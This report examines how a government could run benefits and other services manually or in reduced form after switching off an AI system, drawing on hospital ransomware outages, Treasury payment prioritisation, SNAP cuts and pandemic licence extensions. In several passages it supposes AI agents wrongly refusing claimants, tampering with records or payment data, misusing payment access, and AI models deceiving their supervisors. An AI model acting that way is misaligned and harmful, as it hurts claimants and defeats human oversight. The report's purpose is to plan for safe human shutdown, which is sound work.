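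The HSE stopped systems that hospitals needed, knowing that patients would suffer. This is fairly close to a government switching off an AI system it distrusts, and it is some evidence against the continuity barrier. But the HSE had an easier choice than the minister with the faulty benefits agents, because most of its systems had already failed and it couldn't carry on as before.

### A hospital stay without computers

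A hospital on paper can treat a patient roughly as follows:

1. **Identification.** A clerk writes down the patient's details and gives out a temporary number, because nobody can look up the permanent one. One Irish hospital couldn't open its appointment list, so it could only deal with patients who brought their appointment letters.
2. **Orders.** The doctor writes each request on a form. A form accepts blanks that software would have refused, and the Irish auditor thinks some information went unrecorded for this reason.
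3. **Laboratory results.** A runner carries the form and the sample to the laboratory, where staff type in the details. Another runner brings back the result.
4. **Scans.** The scanner may still work, but in Ireland doctors couldn't share images between sites or compare them with earlier ones.
5. **Medication checks.** A nurse or pharmacist reads the handwritten chart, asks about allergies and other medicines, and looks for dangerous combinations without a computer's warning. Harmful drug reactions may become more common, as *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* points out.
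6. **Transfers.** Staff track beds on a whiteboard and hand patients over in person or by telephone. One Irish surgeon rang a family doctor to ask where a patient was, when the patient had already had the operation.
7. **Re-entry.** Once the computers work again, staff type in everything and match the temporary numbers to the permanent records.

The last step, typing the paper records into the computer system, can take longer than the outage. If an office handles 1,000 cases a day on paper for four weeks and then has enough spare staff to type in 400 a day, it needs another ten weeks to catch up.

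Hospitals also depend on computers in less obvious places. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases around the world, reports that a French hospital had to cancel operations because it could no longer trace which instruments were sterile. The review also collects social media posts in which staff describe failures of door locks, pagers, blood fridges and the tubes that carry samples to the laboratory. Some of these systems, such as door locks, have no paper substitute. Social media posts are weaker evidence than an official review, but the failures they describe are plausible.

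### Ireland's health service, May to September 2021

On the first morning, 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled at least some services, mostly outpatient clinics, scans, some laboratory tests and planned surgery. Emergency care continued. The attack didn't affect the ambulance service, and the COVID-19 vaccination system was offline for only a few hours.

Radiotherapy stopped completely at five centres, where some patients were partway through treatment. The machines deliver a dose that a computer has planned for each patient's tumour, and treatment is unsafe without that plan. Hospitals sent urgent cases to private clinics, and some hospitals used the clinics' scanners to take new images.

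Email and networked telephones failed as well, so staff used mobile phones, fax machines and meetings. The HSE put instructions for its employees on its public website. The loss of email delayed child benefit for newborn babies, because the office that registers births depended on messages from HSE accounts.

The attackers demanded almost $20 million, which the HSE refused to pay, but they released the decryption key anyway six days after the attack. Even with the key, the HSE had decrypted only about 47% of its servers by 14 June and did not finish until 21 September, 130 days after the attack. Recovery would probably have taken much longer without the key, because the HSE's backups were suited to restoring one system at a time, not hundreds.

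The HSE spent €51 million responding to the attack in 2021, of which €14 million was for equipment and other capital costs. This excludes the costs of hospitals that it funds but doesn't run, and the staff time spent keeping paper records and typing them in afterwards, which the HSE couldn't calculate. The real cost of manual operation is therefore unknown, even though both an auditor and a consulting firm examined the case closely.

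The harm to patients is just as uncertain. The auditor couldn't tell which appointments hospitals cancelled because of the attack and which they cancelled because of COVID-19. PwC found too little data to identify the effect on care, partly because staff hadn't yet entered many of the paper records. A government that switches to paper should therefore expect not to know about some of the people it is failing. It could reduce this problem by counting a few things by hand from the first day, such as how many people it turns away.

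### American hospitals

On 1 May 2021, two weeks before the Irish attack, ransomware hit a San Diego hospital group with four acute hospitals and more than 1,300 beds. The group lost its electronic records, imaging systems and telemedicine. Staff kept records on paper, and ambulances took patients elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023).

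A larger attack in September 2020 affected more than 200 sites of Universal Health Services, a national hospital chain, and cost it $67 million. "We are using paper for everything," one clinical worker said. During an attack on another chain in 2022, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for.

Neither large nor small organizations are guaranteed a quick recovery from a cyberattack. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* describes a small hospital group in Indiana whose few technicians spent months on repairs after an attack in October 2021.

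Cancer treatment was again especially vulnerable. When attackers hit a company that stored radiotherapy data for over 40 health systems, Yale New Haven Health had to suspend the treatment of more than 200 cancer patients for over a week and transfer patients to other hospitals. But a proton therapy centre that lost its planning systems, telephones and shared network on a Monday treated 40 patients by Friday. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper for medical physicists, describes both cases, and one of its authors worked through the second attack.

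### How many patients hospitals treated, and how many died

The best measurements come from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, who later revised it and published it in an economics journal. They identified 74 ransomware attacks, which hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used payment records from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, to compare these hospitals, before and during the attacks, with others in the same state. They excluded nearby hospitals, which would be receiving the diverted patients. Nothing they measured about the hospitals consistently predicted when an attack would come, so its timing was probably close to random.

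In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of hospital patients fell by 17–24%, and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the working paper, emergency rooms received 26% fewer patients by ambulance, and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. The number of clinicians at work hardly changed. ACEP (2024), the American emergency physicians' association, likewise says that losing the computers makes staff less efficient even when there are enough beds and supplies.

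A hospital on paper can probably treat less than four-fifths of its usual patients, because that average includes mild attacks that left many systems running. News reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delays to scheduled care in only 31 of the 74 attacks. The recovery within three weeks also reflects the return of computers, and perhaps only partly reflects staff getting better at working without them.

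To measure deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. They did this because hospitals can send new patients elsewhere during an attack, which changes the mix of patients they treat. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers measured that difference at hospitals without an attack and subtracted it.

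Normally about 3.7% of the patients in the study died in hospital. According to the appendix to the published version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, the attacks raised this by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. That is an increase of 34% to 38%, or one additional death for every 71 to 79 patients. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.3 points.

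The size of the increase is also uncertain because the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the additional deaths in hospital may have been of people who would otherwise have died soon after going home. Or the effect could be real but too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over a longer period. Suddenly switching to paper probably kills some patients, but it is less clear how many.

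SecureWorld (2024) reports an earlier estimate from this research of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. The newer results suggest a somewhat higher figure. Neither estimate includes younger patients or those with other insurance.

A short outage may do much less harm. In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack disrupted dozens of hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. It led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and cost £92 million, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. But Dameff and colleagues cite a study that found no rise in deaths that week. Someone halted the attack within 24 hours, and recovery was fairly quick.

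### Where the other patients went

Hospitals working on paper could get by treating fewer patients because other hospitals took the rest. Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments that were near the San Diego group but had not lost their computers. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
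|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Visits to the departments rose by 15%, but the number of patients who gave up waiting more than doubled. A modest rise in demand can do disproportionate damage in a place that is already busy. Stroke patients didn't wait longer for a brain scan, so the departments apparently protected the most urgent cases at the expense of others.

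This was a single attack with no comparison city. Visits also stayed well above their earlier level afterwards, which suggests that part of the rise had another cause, perhaps patients returning as the pandemic eased. The national data are more reassuring, as Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths at nearby hospitals.

Neighbouring hospitals or offices can't help if they all use the same AI system and the government switches it off everywhere at once. Ireland came closest to that situation, but it could turn to private hospitals. A benefits agency has no private equivalent that could take a fifth of its claimants. It could switch off the AI one region at a time and have staff in other regions take some of the work, but only if it can tolerate the fault for a few more weeks.

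### Atlanta, Baltimore, St. Paul and Nevada

City and state governments have used paper for less of their work than hospitals, and have simply stopped more of it.

Ransomware struck Atlanta on 22 March 2018 and at least partly disabled over a third of the city's 424 software programs. Police officers wrote reports by hand. The municipal court postponed hearings, and residents couldn't pay water bills or traffic fines online. Emergency calls still got through. The attackers demanded about $51,000, but the city hired security and consulting companies instead of paying. Estimates of the total cost went as high as $17 million.

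Ransomware attackers hit Baltimore on 7 May 2019, and the city also refused to pay. House sales stalled because the city must first confirm what the owner owes in taxes and water charges, and officials couldn't look this up. About two weeks later the city introduced a manual procedure. If staff couldn't confirm the debts, a sale could go ahead once someone signed a promise to pay any found later. The city didn't send out water bills again until August. It put the cost of the attack at about $18 million, much of it in lost or late revenue.

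Baltimore's solution is worth copying. The city had no paper record to replace its database, so it let people go ahead on a promise and planned to correct mistakes afterwards. A benefits agency could similarly ask new claimants to sign a statement of their income, pay them based on that statement, and check it once the agency has a working system. This would allow some fraud, but keeping the first payments small would limit it.

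In July 2025 St. Paul, Minnesota, shut down its own network after detecting an attack. Online payments stopped, but emergency calls continued. The city and its contractors could not handle the response alone, so the governor sent cyber specialists from the National Guard. About 3,500 employees had to reset their passwords in person. Even an administrative step like this takes days when nobody can trust the network, and it would probably also be necessary after switching off AI agents that had access to staff accounts.

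Nevada discovered an attack on its state government on 24 August 2025. Offices closed for several days, and several agencies lost their telephones and websites, according to The Record. Residents couldn't get driving licences and employers couldn't run background checks on new staff, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The state paid its employees on time and restored its services in 28 days without paying a ransom.

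According to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025), the governor's office credits the recovery to instructions and supplier contracts that the state had prepared beforehand. Outside companies cost $1.3 million. Fifty state employees worked 4,212 hours of overtime, or about 21 hours each per week for four weeks. Few people could keep that up for a year. These figures don't include what the closure cost residents and businesses.

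Nevada also put some state workers on paid leave. They were available and presumably knew the rules, but they could do little without their systems. So keeping staff is not enough to run services by hand. Staff also need records they can read, forms to fill in and the authority to decide without a computer's approval.

Driving licences and house sales can wait for a few weeks, though at considerable expense, as licensing did during the federal shutdowns. Hospitals couldn't make most of their patients wait, which is probably why they put much more effort into working on paper. The governments' experience is therefore poor evidence of what a city could do by hand if it had to.

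### What worked on paper and what failed first

In Ireland, the services that coped best were those that had never stopped using paper records, such as community clinics, where staff adapted quickly. Elsewhere, the HSE found that some employees, presumably younger ones or those from the most modern hospitals, had never used a paper system and risked missing information because the layout was unfamiliar. The places with the best technology were therefore at a disadvantage, and an agency using AI agents would be at an even greater disadvantage.

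Preparation helped, though it was patchy. Some hospitals had manual procedures that staff had rehearsed, while others made them up on the day. The four maternity hospitals with electronic records had planned for a short outage but not a long one. At some sites, staff could not access the continuity plans because nobody had printed them.

Looking up past records was the first task to fail almost everywhere. Paper works well for recording new events, but it can't supply a history that exists only on a server. The table compares record lookup with other kinds of work and shows what a benefits agency might need.

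| Kind of work | How well paper coped | What a benefits agency would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a new case | Well, but slowly | Printed forms that ask for everything a decision requires |
| Looking up a history | Badly from the first hour | A recent printed or separately stored list of claimants and payments |
| Checking for conflicts, such as two drugs or a second income | Less reliably, and only with trained staff | Simple written rules, and power to correct mistakes later |
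| Complicated calculations, such as a radiotherapy plan | Not at all | A flat payment that needs no calculation |
| Passing information between offices | Adequately for small numbers | Telephones and couriers that don't depend on the same network |

If hospital staff lost a patient's history, they could ask the patient, take another blood sample or repeat a scan. A caseworker with an empty file can also ask a claimant about income and disability, but the claimant has a financial interest in the answer and may be one of thousands calling that day. Running benefits on paper would therefore probably be harder than the hospital cases suggest.

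In other respects a benefits agency would have an easier time. Switching off its AI agents needn't affect email, telephones or the claims database, unless the agents run them or may have tampered with them. The agency can also choose the day, and print lists and call in staff beforehand. The HSE had none of these advantages, and its employees were already tired from more than a year of the pandemic. Managers were so worried about burnout that they brought in occupational health staff and introduced rotas.

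### Everyone expected the computers to come back

The people running these fallbacks knew they were all temporary. In Ireland, many expected days or weeks of disruption and realised only later that it would take months. Staff carried samples by hand and sent patient details through personal email and WhatsApp because it seemed better than stopping care. Most workarounds were meant to replace a single system for a limited time, and nobody had designed them for an outage of every system that lasted until September.

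Because staff expected the computers to return, they could postpone routine appointments, put up with incomplete notes and leave bills unsent until then. By August 2021 the HSE was telling employees to stop using personal email and delete the data, but some hospitals said they had no clear instructions on how to sort out the records. PwC warned that some of the paper records were likely to contain duplicate, incomplete or incorrect data.

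A government that permanently removes an AI system has to decide early what its paper files are for, because it can't count on typing them into a computer next month. If a new computer system is coming, each form should record cases in a format that system can accept. If people will take over permanently, the agency needs filing, supervision and appeals that can handle the full caseload, and its plan has to include the postponed work from the start.

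## Paying only the most urgent bills from an automated payment system

A benefits agency can take new claims on paper, but it can't pay two million people that way within days. If it switched off its AI agents, it would probably keep its payment software running and try to send urgent payments while holding doubtful ones. The US Treasury and members of Congress have argued for years about whether the government's payment systems could do something similar.

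### The route of a federal payment

Most US agencies don't send out their own money. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) describes the usual route:

1. The agency reviews and approves its payments and certifies a file that lists them.
2. It submits the file through a program called the Secure Payment System to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that pays most federal bills.
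3. The bureau's Payment Automation Manager validates the file, screens it for some kinds of improper payment and sorts the payments into groups.
4. The bureau sends the groups to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which makes the payments, mostly by electronic transfer.
5. Other software records the payments in the government's accounts.

An agency decides who is entitled to a payment before the Treasury sees it. The Treasury can check the payment file for errors, but probably only the agency knows which recipients would go hungry if their money came late.

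The Treasury pays interest and principal on the national debt separately, through the Fedwire Securities System, which carries only securities-related payments. The system automatically credits the accounts of the banks that hold the bonds by 9:15 a.m. on the due date. The New York Fed, which operates the system, told Congress it could withhold payment on a particular security if the Treasury instructed it to by about 7:30 that morning. But it could not pay only some holders, or pay everyone less, without software changes that would probably take years.

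### What officials planned when the money might run out

Congress limits how much the Treasury may borrow. Once the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can usually keep paying its bills for some months by using its cash and some accounting measures. If these ran out, it could spend only what came in each day. Unlike in a funding lapse, agencies could still lawfully commit money, but the Treasury couldn't pay all the resulting bills on time. GAO's *Debt Limit* (2026) counts 13 debt limit impasses between 2011 and 2025. Congress raised or suspended the limit each time, so no administration has yet had to choose which bills to pay.

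In the summer of 2011, the US Treasury came close to being unable to pay all its bills. The Treasury Office of Inspector General (2012) reported that officials had considered selling assets, cutting every payment by the same percentage, paying some bills before others, and delaying all payments. They thought that selling assets would buy very little time and that the payment systems couldn't easily make across-the-board cuts. They also saw no fair way to choose among more than 80 million payments a month. Congress had not ranked the payments, and the software made them in the order they came due.

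Officials considered delay the least harmful option. The Treasury would wait until it had enough cash for all of one day's bills, pay them, and start saving for the next day's. A pensioner and a furniture supplier due money on the same day would therefore wait equally long. If the Treasury collected 80% of what it owed each day, it would be four days behind after 20 days, and the delay would keep growing.

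A Federal Reserve transcript from 1 August 2011 records a somewhat different plan. Louise Roseman, the official responsible for payment systems, told colleagues that the Treasury would pay the debt on time and hold back other payments to save for future interest, even on days when it had enough cash to make them. It would release a payment file only when it was sure it could cover the whole file. Officials had agreed on this on the Friday evening and finished writing it down on the Sunday, two days before the Treasury's borrowing authority was due to run out. The inspector general found that no final plan reached the President, so the two accounts may describe different drafts.

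### Whether the software could choose

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told senators in October 2013 that the payment system "was not designed to be turned off selectively". Assistant Secretary Alastair Fitzpayne gave a more precise answer in a letter to a House committee in May 2014, sent on the day the committee was due to authorise subpoenas for the Treasury's plans. He wrote that the New York Fed's systems would be "technologically capable" of paying principal and interest while the Treasury held back other kinds of payment, but that this would be "entirely experimental" and unacceptably risky.

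The House Financial Services Committee majority staff's report *The Obama Administration's Debt Ceiling Subterfuge* (2016) treats the letter as an admission that the Treasury had misled Congress. The Heritage Foundation's *At the Debt Limit* cites the investigation as evidence that paying the debt first is feasible. But the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Prioritization of Debt-Related Payments is Technically Possible But Risky* (2014) points out that the letter covers only the debt. Tax refunds, veterans' benefits and payments to doctors go through different software, and Fitzpayne didn't claim that the Treasury could choose among them.

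Sceptics doubt that the US Treasury could pay only its most urgent bills. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Debt Limit Default Is Default, Even Under a “Prioritization” Scheme* quotes Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who warned in 2023 against assuming that such a scheme was feasible. It also quotes the Bipartisan Policy Center's later judgment that prioritising payments other than those on the debt would require a massive and perhaps impossible reprogramming effort.

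The House staff did find that officials had talked through scenarios in 2011 and 2013 in which Congress ordered them to put Social Security and veterans' benefits first as well. In these tabletop exercises, officials only discussed what they would do. The exercises strongly suggest that officials took the idea seriously, but they are weak evidence that the software could carry it out.

Roseman's view in 2011 is probably the most reliable. She was speaking to colleagues at a meeting whose transcript would stay private for years, so she had less reason than Lew or the House staff to exaggerate how easy or hard the task would be. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, asked her whether the government could obey a law that gave priority to several major categories of spending. She suspected that the Treasury could do it, given at least "weeks, not days", but she would have little confidence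 in the procedures until somebody had tested them. She added that the Treasury had recently agreed to do things that it had earlier doubted it could do.

Holding back a whole category of payments therefore looks feasible with some weeks' notice, and holding back one agency's files may be easier still because they arrive separately. Picking out the neediest people within a category is much harder unless the file already identifies them.

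The recipients' systems also have to handle late payments. Roseman thought the Federal Reserve could cope with late payments on the debt but that many financial firms could not, because their software's designers had never imagined that the payments could be late. Some banks had asked whether they should prepare, and Jeffrey Lacker, who headed a regional reserve bank, said he had been unable to tell them what to prepare for.

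### Legal and political obstacles

In 1985 GAO concluded that the Treasury was free to pay bills in whatever order best served the country. The Treasury has since taken the opposite view, that every spending law has equal standing and that it can't choose which bills to pay first unless Congress tells it how. The law doesn't specify an order, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Binding Debt Limit* (2024) describes both interpretations without settling the question. It reports no known presidential order or federal rule that approved a ranking.

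A 1974 law restricts the President's power to withhold money that Congress has provided, because Richard Nixon had used that power against programmes he disliked. If the Treasury could choose which bills to delay, a president could use delays to do much the same thing. Money provided for one year can expire during a delay, which would cancel the spending. A legislature that wants selective stops should therefore specify in advance which payments come first, who can order a stop and when it ends.

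GAO's *Debt Limit* (2024) urges Congress to remove the problem by abolishing the limit and deciding on borrowing when it decides on spending and taxes. By February 2026, Congress had enacted no bill that would do so. This is sensible advice about debt, but it would not help a benefits agency that has plenty of money and no longer trusts the system that decides who gets it.

The political obstacle is that some people gain if a selective stop looks impossible. The House staff accused the Treasury of hiding its plans in order to put pressure on Congress, and they quoted internal New York Fed emails from September 2013 that describe the Treasury as "adamant" that it would pay the debt. The staff worked for the administration's opponents, and the committee never adopted their report, but the emails are hard to dismiss. A supplier or ministry that runs an AI system could similarly insist that the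 system can only be stopped completely or not at all, and an auditor should ask for a demonstration of that claim.

The Treasury's critics also had an interest, since a workable ranking would have strengthened their position in negotiations. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that default becomes more likely if it looks manageable, and that giving any group priority makes the others wait longer. Bernanke worried that discussing the plans openly might unsettle markets. A government planning a switch-off, however, wants the stop to look manageable, so it has much less reason to keep its plans secret.

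### Changes to the Treasury's systems in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) placed a team in the Treasury. According to GAO, one of the team's projects was to flag foreign aid payments so that the State Department could review them. This is a limited selective stop, or at least the first step of one. But flagging one category for people to check is far easier than ranking everything the government pays, so the project is only weak evidence that a broad selective stop has become easier.

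The power to interfere with payments needs protection. The bureau mistakenly gave a member of the team the ability to create, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System. It corrected this the next day, before the person had logged in, and GAO found no sign of any changes. But the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO examined. A person who can hold back pensions for a good reason, or an AI agent with the same access, can also do it to punish a region or extort money. At a minimum, a selective stop should require two officials and leave a record that neither can erase.

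### Partial food benefits in November 2025

The dispute over food benefits in November 2025 is a better test, because states had to change the amounts their software paid. The Department of Agriculture calculated that it had $4.65 billion in emergency funds, enough for about half of the month's benefits, according to Agri-Pulse. Each state then had to work out a smaller payment for every household.

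Reducing benefits was harder than it sounds because the department told states to lower the maximum benefit, which meant recalculating every case. A household normally receives the maximum for its size minus about 30% of its income after deductions. If the maximum is $600 and that 30% comes to $300, the household receives $300. Halving the maximum would leave it with nothing, whereas halving its benefit would leave it with $150. Lowering the maximum protects people with no income, which is a reasonable aim.

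Patrick Penn, a senior official at the department, told a federal court that the changes would take some states "anywhere from a few weeks to up to several months", CBS News reported. He also warned that staff who overrode the software by hand might pay the wrong amounts. Minnesota expected to need at least six weeks and Pennsylvania nine to 12 days, according to TribLive. WHYY's *SNAP partial benefits will be delayed by Trump admin’s red-tape process* reports that Pennsylvania asked to pay everyone half of their current benefit instead, which would not "require any foundational systems changes".

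The department issued its first instructions on 4 November, based on a 50% cut, and replaced them the next day with instructions based on a 35% cut, according to the Food Research & Action Center. States that had begun reprogramming their systems had to change the figures again.

Some states were much faster than Penn's estimate. The Food Research & Action Center's *Government Shutdown SNAP State Communications Tracker* (2025) shows partial benefits going out in one state by about 8 November, four days after the first instructions, while Indiana expected to need until the 12th. The funding lapse ended that day, making the reduced payments unnecessary, so nobody knows whether Minnesota would have needed six weeks. The states that gave long estimates also had an incentive to do so, because they were arguing in court for full benefits.

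Full payments needed no new calculation. A judge ordered them on 6 November, and Kansas had paid everyone by the end of the next day instead of staggering the payments as usual. Paying people in full was therefore quicker than paying them in part. Brandon Lipps, a former official at the department, explained to Agri-Pulse that nobody had designed the systems to issue partial benefits.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that on 8 November, after the Supreme Court paused the order for full payments, the department told states to "immediately undo" any they had made. By then some families had presumably bought groceries with the money. A selective stop has to happen before the payments go out, because recovering them later would be slow and would hurt people who had already spent the money.

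### A payment file that staff can divide

An agency can avoid most of these difficulties if it prepares its payment file well before a switch-off. Each payment needs a few extra fields:

- how urgent it is, under a fixed rule such as whether the person has any other income
- the latest acceptable payment date
- who last changed the amount or the bank account, and when
- the last amount that the agency has good reason to trust

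A short program outside the AI agents' control should then hold or release payments according to these fields. It should queue held payments instead of deleting them, and let officials enter a flat percentage without reprogramming. The agents shouldn't assign the urgency codes, since a faulty agent could mark the wrong people as able to wait. Departments may also be tempted to code everything as urgent, so someone outside them should check a sample of the codes.

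The benefits agency has the cash to pay every amount it can verify, unlike a government that has run out of cash and has to rank its payments by urgency alone. For the agency, urgency matters only in deciding whether to pay doubtful amounts before or after checking them.

Suppose Monday's file contains two million benefit payments and 50,000 other items. Staff compare the file, including the bank details, with a copy they stored before the fault appeared.

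| Payment | Number | Comparison with the stored copy | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, no other income | 700,000 | Same | Pay on Monday |
| Benefit, no other income | 50,000 | Different amount | Pay the earlier amount on Monday and check it afterwards |
| Benefit, some other income | 1,150,000 | Same | Pay on Monday |
| Benefit, some other income | 100,000 | Different amount | Hold, check and pay by Thursday |
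| Suppliers' bills and small corrections | 50,000 | Not compared | Hold for up to 30 days |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1.9 million people receive money on Monday. If 1,000 staff can each check 30 cases a day, they finish the 100,000 held benefits on Thursday and the other 50,000 doubtful ones on Friday. Checking all two million cases before paying anyone would take them 67 working days. The plan would work less well if the agents had changed most of the amounts or if the fault was older than the stored copy. New claimants with no earlier amount would need a caseworker at once.

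The file also leaves out the people whose wrongful refusals by the agents prompted the switch-off, because they have no payment to release. Staff would have to look for names that are in the stored copy but not in Monday's file, and put those people back unless they were removed for a lawful reason, such as a death. Claimants whom the agents refused on their first application won't be in either file, so the agency also needs a separate list of refusals that it can read without the agents.

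Before relying on any of this, the agency should run the program on a real file every few months, with a bank taking part but no money moving. As a small live test, it could also hold some suppliers' bills for a day, within their normal payment terms, to check whether the payments are held and all go out the next morning.

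## Designing a reduced service that can run without the AI

With a well-prepared payment file, the benefits agency can make one Monday's payments without its AI agents. If the agents stay off for months, the file will go out of date as people lose jobs, have children, move house and apply for the first time. The agency needs rules, written in advance, on which of these changes it will still handle and how approximate its decisions may be.

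### Eight ways to do less

| Reduced service | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating last month's payments | Staff need only a stored file, and nobody on it has to apply. | It leaves out new claimants and pays some people who no longer qualify. |
| Flat emergency payments | Staff have nothing to calculate. | The sum is too small for some people, and easy money attracts fraud. |
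| Extending licences automatically | One order replaces thousands of decisions. | It does nothing for first-time applicants, and some unsafe holders keep their licences. |
| Postponing tax returns while withholding continues | Employers still deduct tax from wages, so much of the revenue keeps arriving. | Refunds come late, and so does money from the self-employed. |
| Suspending eligibility reviews | Nobody loses a benefit over a missing form, and reviewers can work on new claims. | The agency pays more and more people who no longer qualify. |
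| Simple rule-based software | It is fast, and staff can read every rule. | It can't judge matters of degree, such as disability. |
| An older or rival AI model | It keeps most of the speed. | It may share the fault. |
| Manual casework for urgent cases | People can deal with unusual cases and answer for their decisions. | Staff can handle only a fraction of the normal load. |

An agency can avoid making decisions by repeating payments, paying flat sums, extending licences, postponing returns or suspending reviews. It can start these measures quickly, but it still has to make many of the decisions later. Software, another model or caseworkers can keep the service running for longer, but someone has to build, test or train them beforehand.

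Rule-based software works well for checking age, household size and income limits. Letting it do more is risky, as Michigan's MiDAS showed when it wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. A safer program could approve a claim or pass it to a caseworker, but could never refuse a claim or accuse anyone.

Going back to an earlier version of the AI model is probably the best option if a recent update caused the fault. This only works if the supplier still offers that version or the agency has its own copy, and if someone has tested it on current law. An old model may also be easier to fool, since dishonest applicants will be using new ones. The agency could instead use a rival model and limit it to approving simple claims. Neither option would help a government that suspects AI models in general of deceiving their supervisors.

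The pandemic provides little evidence about these two options, because no benefits agency in 2020 had a spare AI model. But governments tried most of the other options on a very large scale.

### Britain extends driving licences

Between March and June 2020, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) had fewer than 1,000 people working at its Swansea site, compared with about 3,300 normally. *Investigation into the management of backlogs in driving licence applications* (2022), by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending for Parliament, describes the response. In June a change in the law added seven months to every photocard licence due to expire between February and August. In September the government increased the extension to 11 months and included licences expiring up to the end of the year. Bus and lorry drivers who couldn't get the usual medical examination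 could get a one-year licence without it.

Section 88 of Britain's Road Traffic Act already provided a second protection. Someone who has applied to renew a licence may be able to keep driving while the agency decides, unless a doctor has advised against it. For paper applications, the agency put bus and lorry drivers first, because they couldn't work without a licence, and largely paused the rest.

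The extension only postponed the work. Online applications fell from 9.5 million in the year before the pandemic to 7.6 million the next year, then rose to 11.5 million in 2021–22, so the later excess roughly matched the earlier shortfall. Some of the rise came from people who switched from paper, but most of the postponed renewals seem to have arrived later. The website processed 97% of ordinary online applications within three working days in 2021–22. If AI administration were switched off, an agency might have no such website, and its staff would have to process the postponed renewals.

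Applications that needed staff went much worse. The number in progress reached 1.1 million in September 2021, more than five times the usual level, and the agency didn't clear the standard ones until mid-2022. About three million people had suffered delays by early 2023, and some said they had lost their jobs because they couldn't drive, according to Dunton (2023, *DVLA criticised for ‘antiquated’ operations and unclear modernisation strategy*).

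Drivers with medical conditions accounted for 4% of licence applications but occupied about half of the staff who dealt with drivers, so one medical case took roughly 24 times as much staff time as an ordinary one. The ratio may be somewhat high because the agency was working through a backlog at the time. Many medical decisions also depended on family doctors, whose professional bodies had told them in March 2020 to stop answering the agency's requests. A planner who counts only cases will overestimate how much work caseworkers can do, particularly if software has been handling the easy ones.

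People who are unsure of their legal position also take up staff time. Calls about driving licences rose from 442,000 a month before the pandemic to 3.5 million a month in 2021–22, though many were repeat attempts. The number answered fell from 370,000 to 129,000 a month. Nobody knows how many drivers were aware of their rights under section 88. An agency that extends licences should write to every holder with the new expiry date, and tell employers and insurers too.

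### America stops removing people from Medicaid

States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. During the pandemic, Congress gave states more money on condition that they removed almost nobody except people who died, moved away or asked to leave. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* reports that enrolment in Medicaid and a related programme for children grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023. The pause in removals was one reason for this growth.

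Then the states had to review nearly everyone. By September 2024 they had completed 89 million reviews and removed 26.8 million people. About 70% of those removals, or nearly 19 million, were for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. Some of these people no longer qualified anyway, but others evidently still did, since about 14% of those who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 were enrolled again by March 2024.

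Suspending reviews was easy and protected people for three years. Much of the harm came when the suspension ended, and its extent depended partly on each state's approach. Maine, which paused procedural removals for a year, removed 8% of the people it reviewed, while Montana removed 53%. States completed over 60% of renewals from data they already held, without asking the person for anything. A benefits agency would need a way to do this without its AI agents, perhaps a simple program that checks names against wage records.

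A reduced service could also avoid much of the backlog after a shutdown. An agency that reviews each of its two million claimants once a year does about 167,000 reviews a month. A six-month suspension leaves a million undone, and clearing them over the next 12 months would raise the monthly load to 250,000, 50% more than usual. But if the agency cancels the missed reviews and waits for each person's next annual date, there is no backlog. It will overpay some people for up to a year longer, which is probably cheaper than hiring the reviewers and safer for the claimants.

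### People who are not on last month's list

Repeating past payments and suspending reviews don't help people who become poor after the switch-off. Suppose 50,000 people a month start to qualify for the agency's benefits and 50,000 stop qualifying. After one month, repeated payments would miss 50,000 people in need and go to 50,000 who no longer qualify. After six months, each group could number 300,000. At $600 a payment, the wrong payments would then cost $180 million a month. The agency's accounts would show that cost but not the people missing out, because the agency would spend nothing on them.

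Changes in circumstances are hard to handle even for people on the list. Someone who loses a part-time job is due more money, and someone who changes banks may not be paid at all. Staff have to find the old record, judge the new evidence and change the amount, which is almost as much work as deciding a claim.

In 2020, the United States had to pay millions of new claimants quickly. A law of 27 March created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for the self-employed and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Applicants certified for themselves that they had lost work because of COVID-19. Even so, it took until the end of May for most states to start paying, according to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022). The states it studied had trouble with software and staffing.

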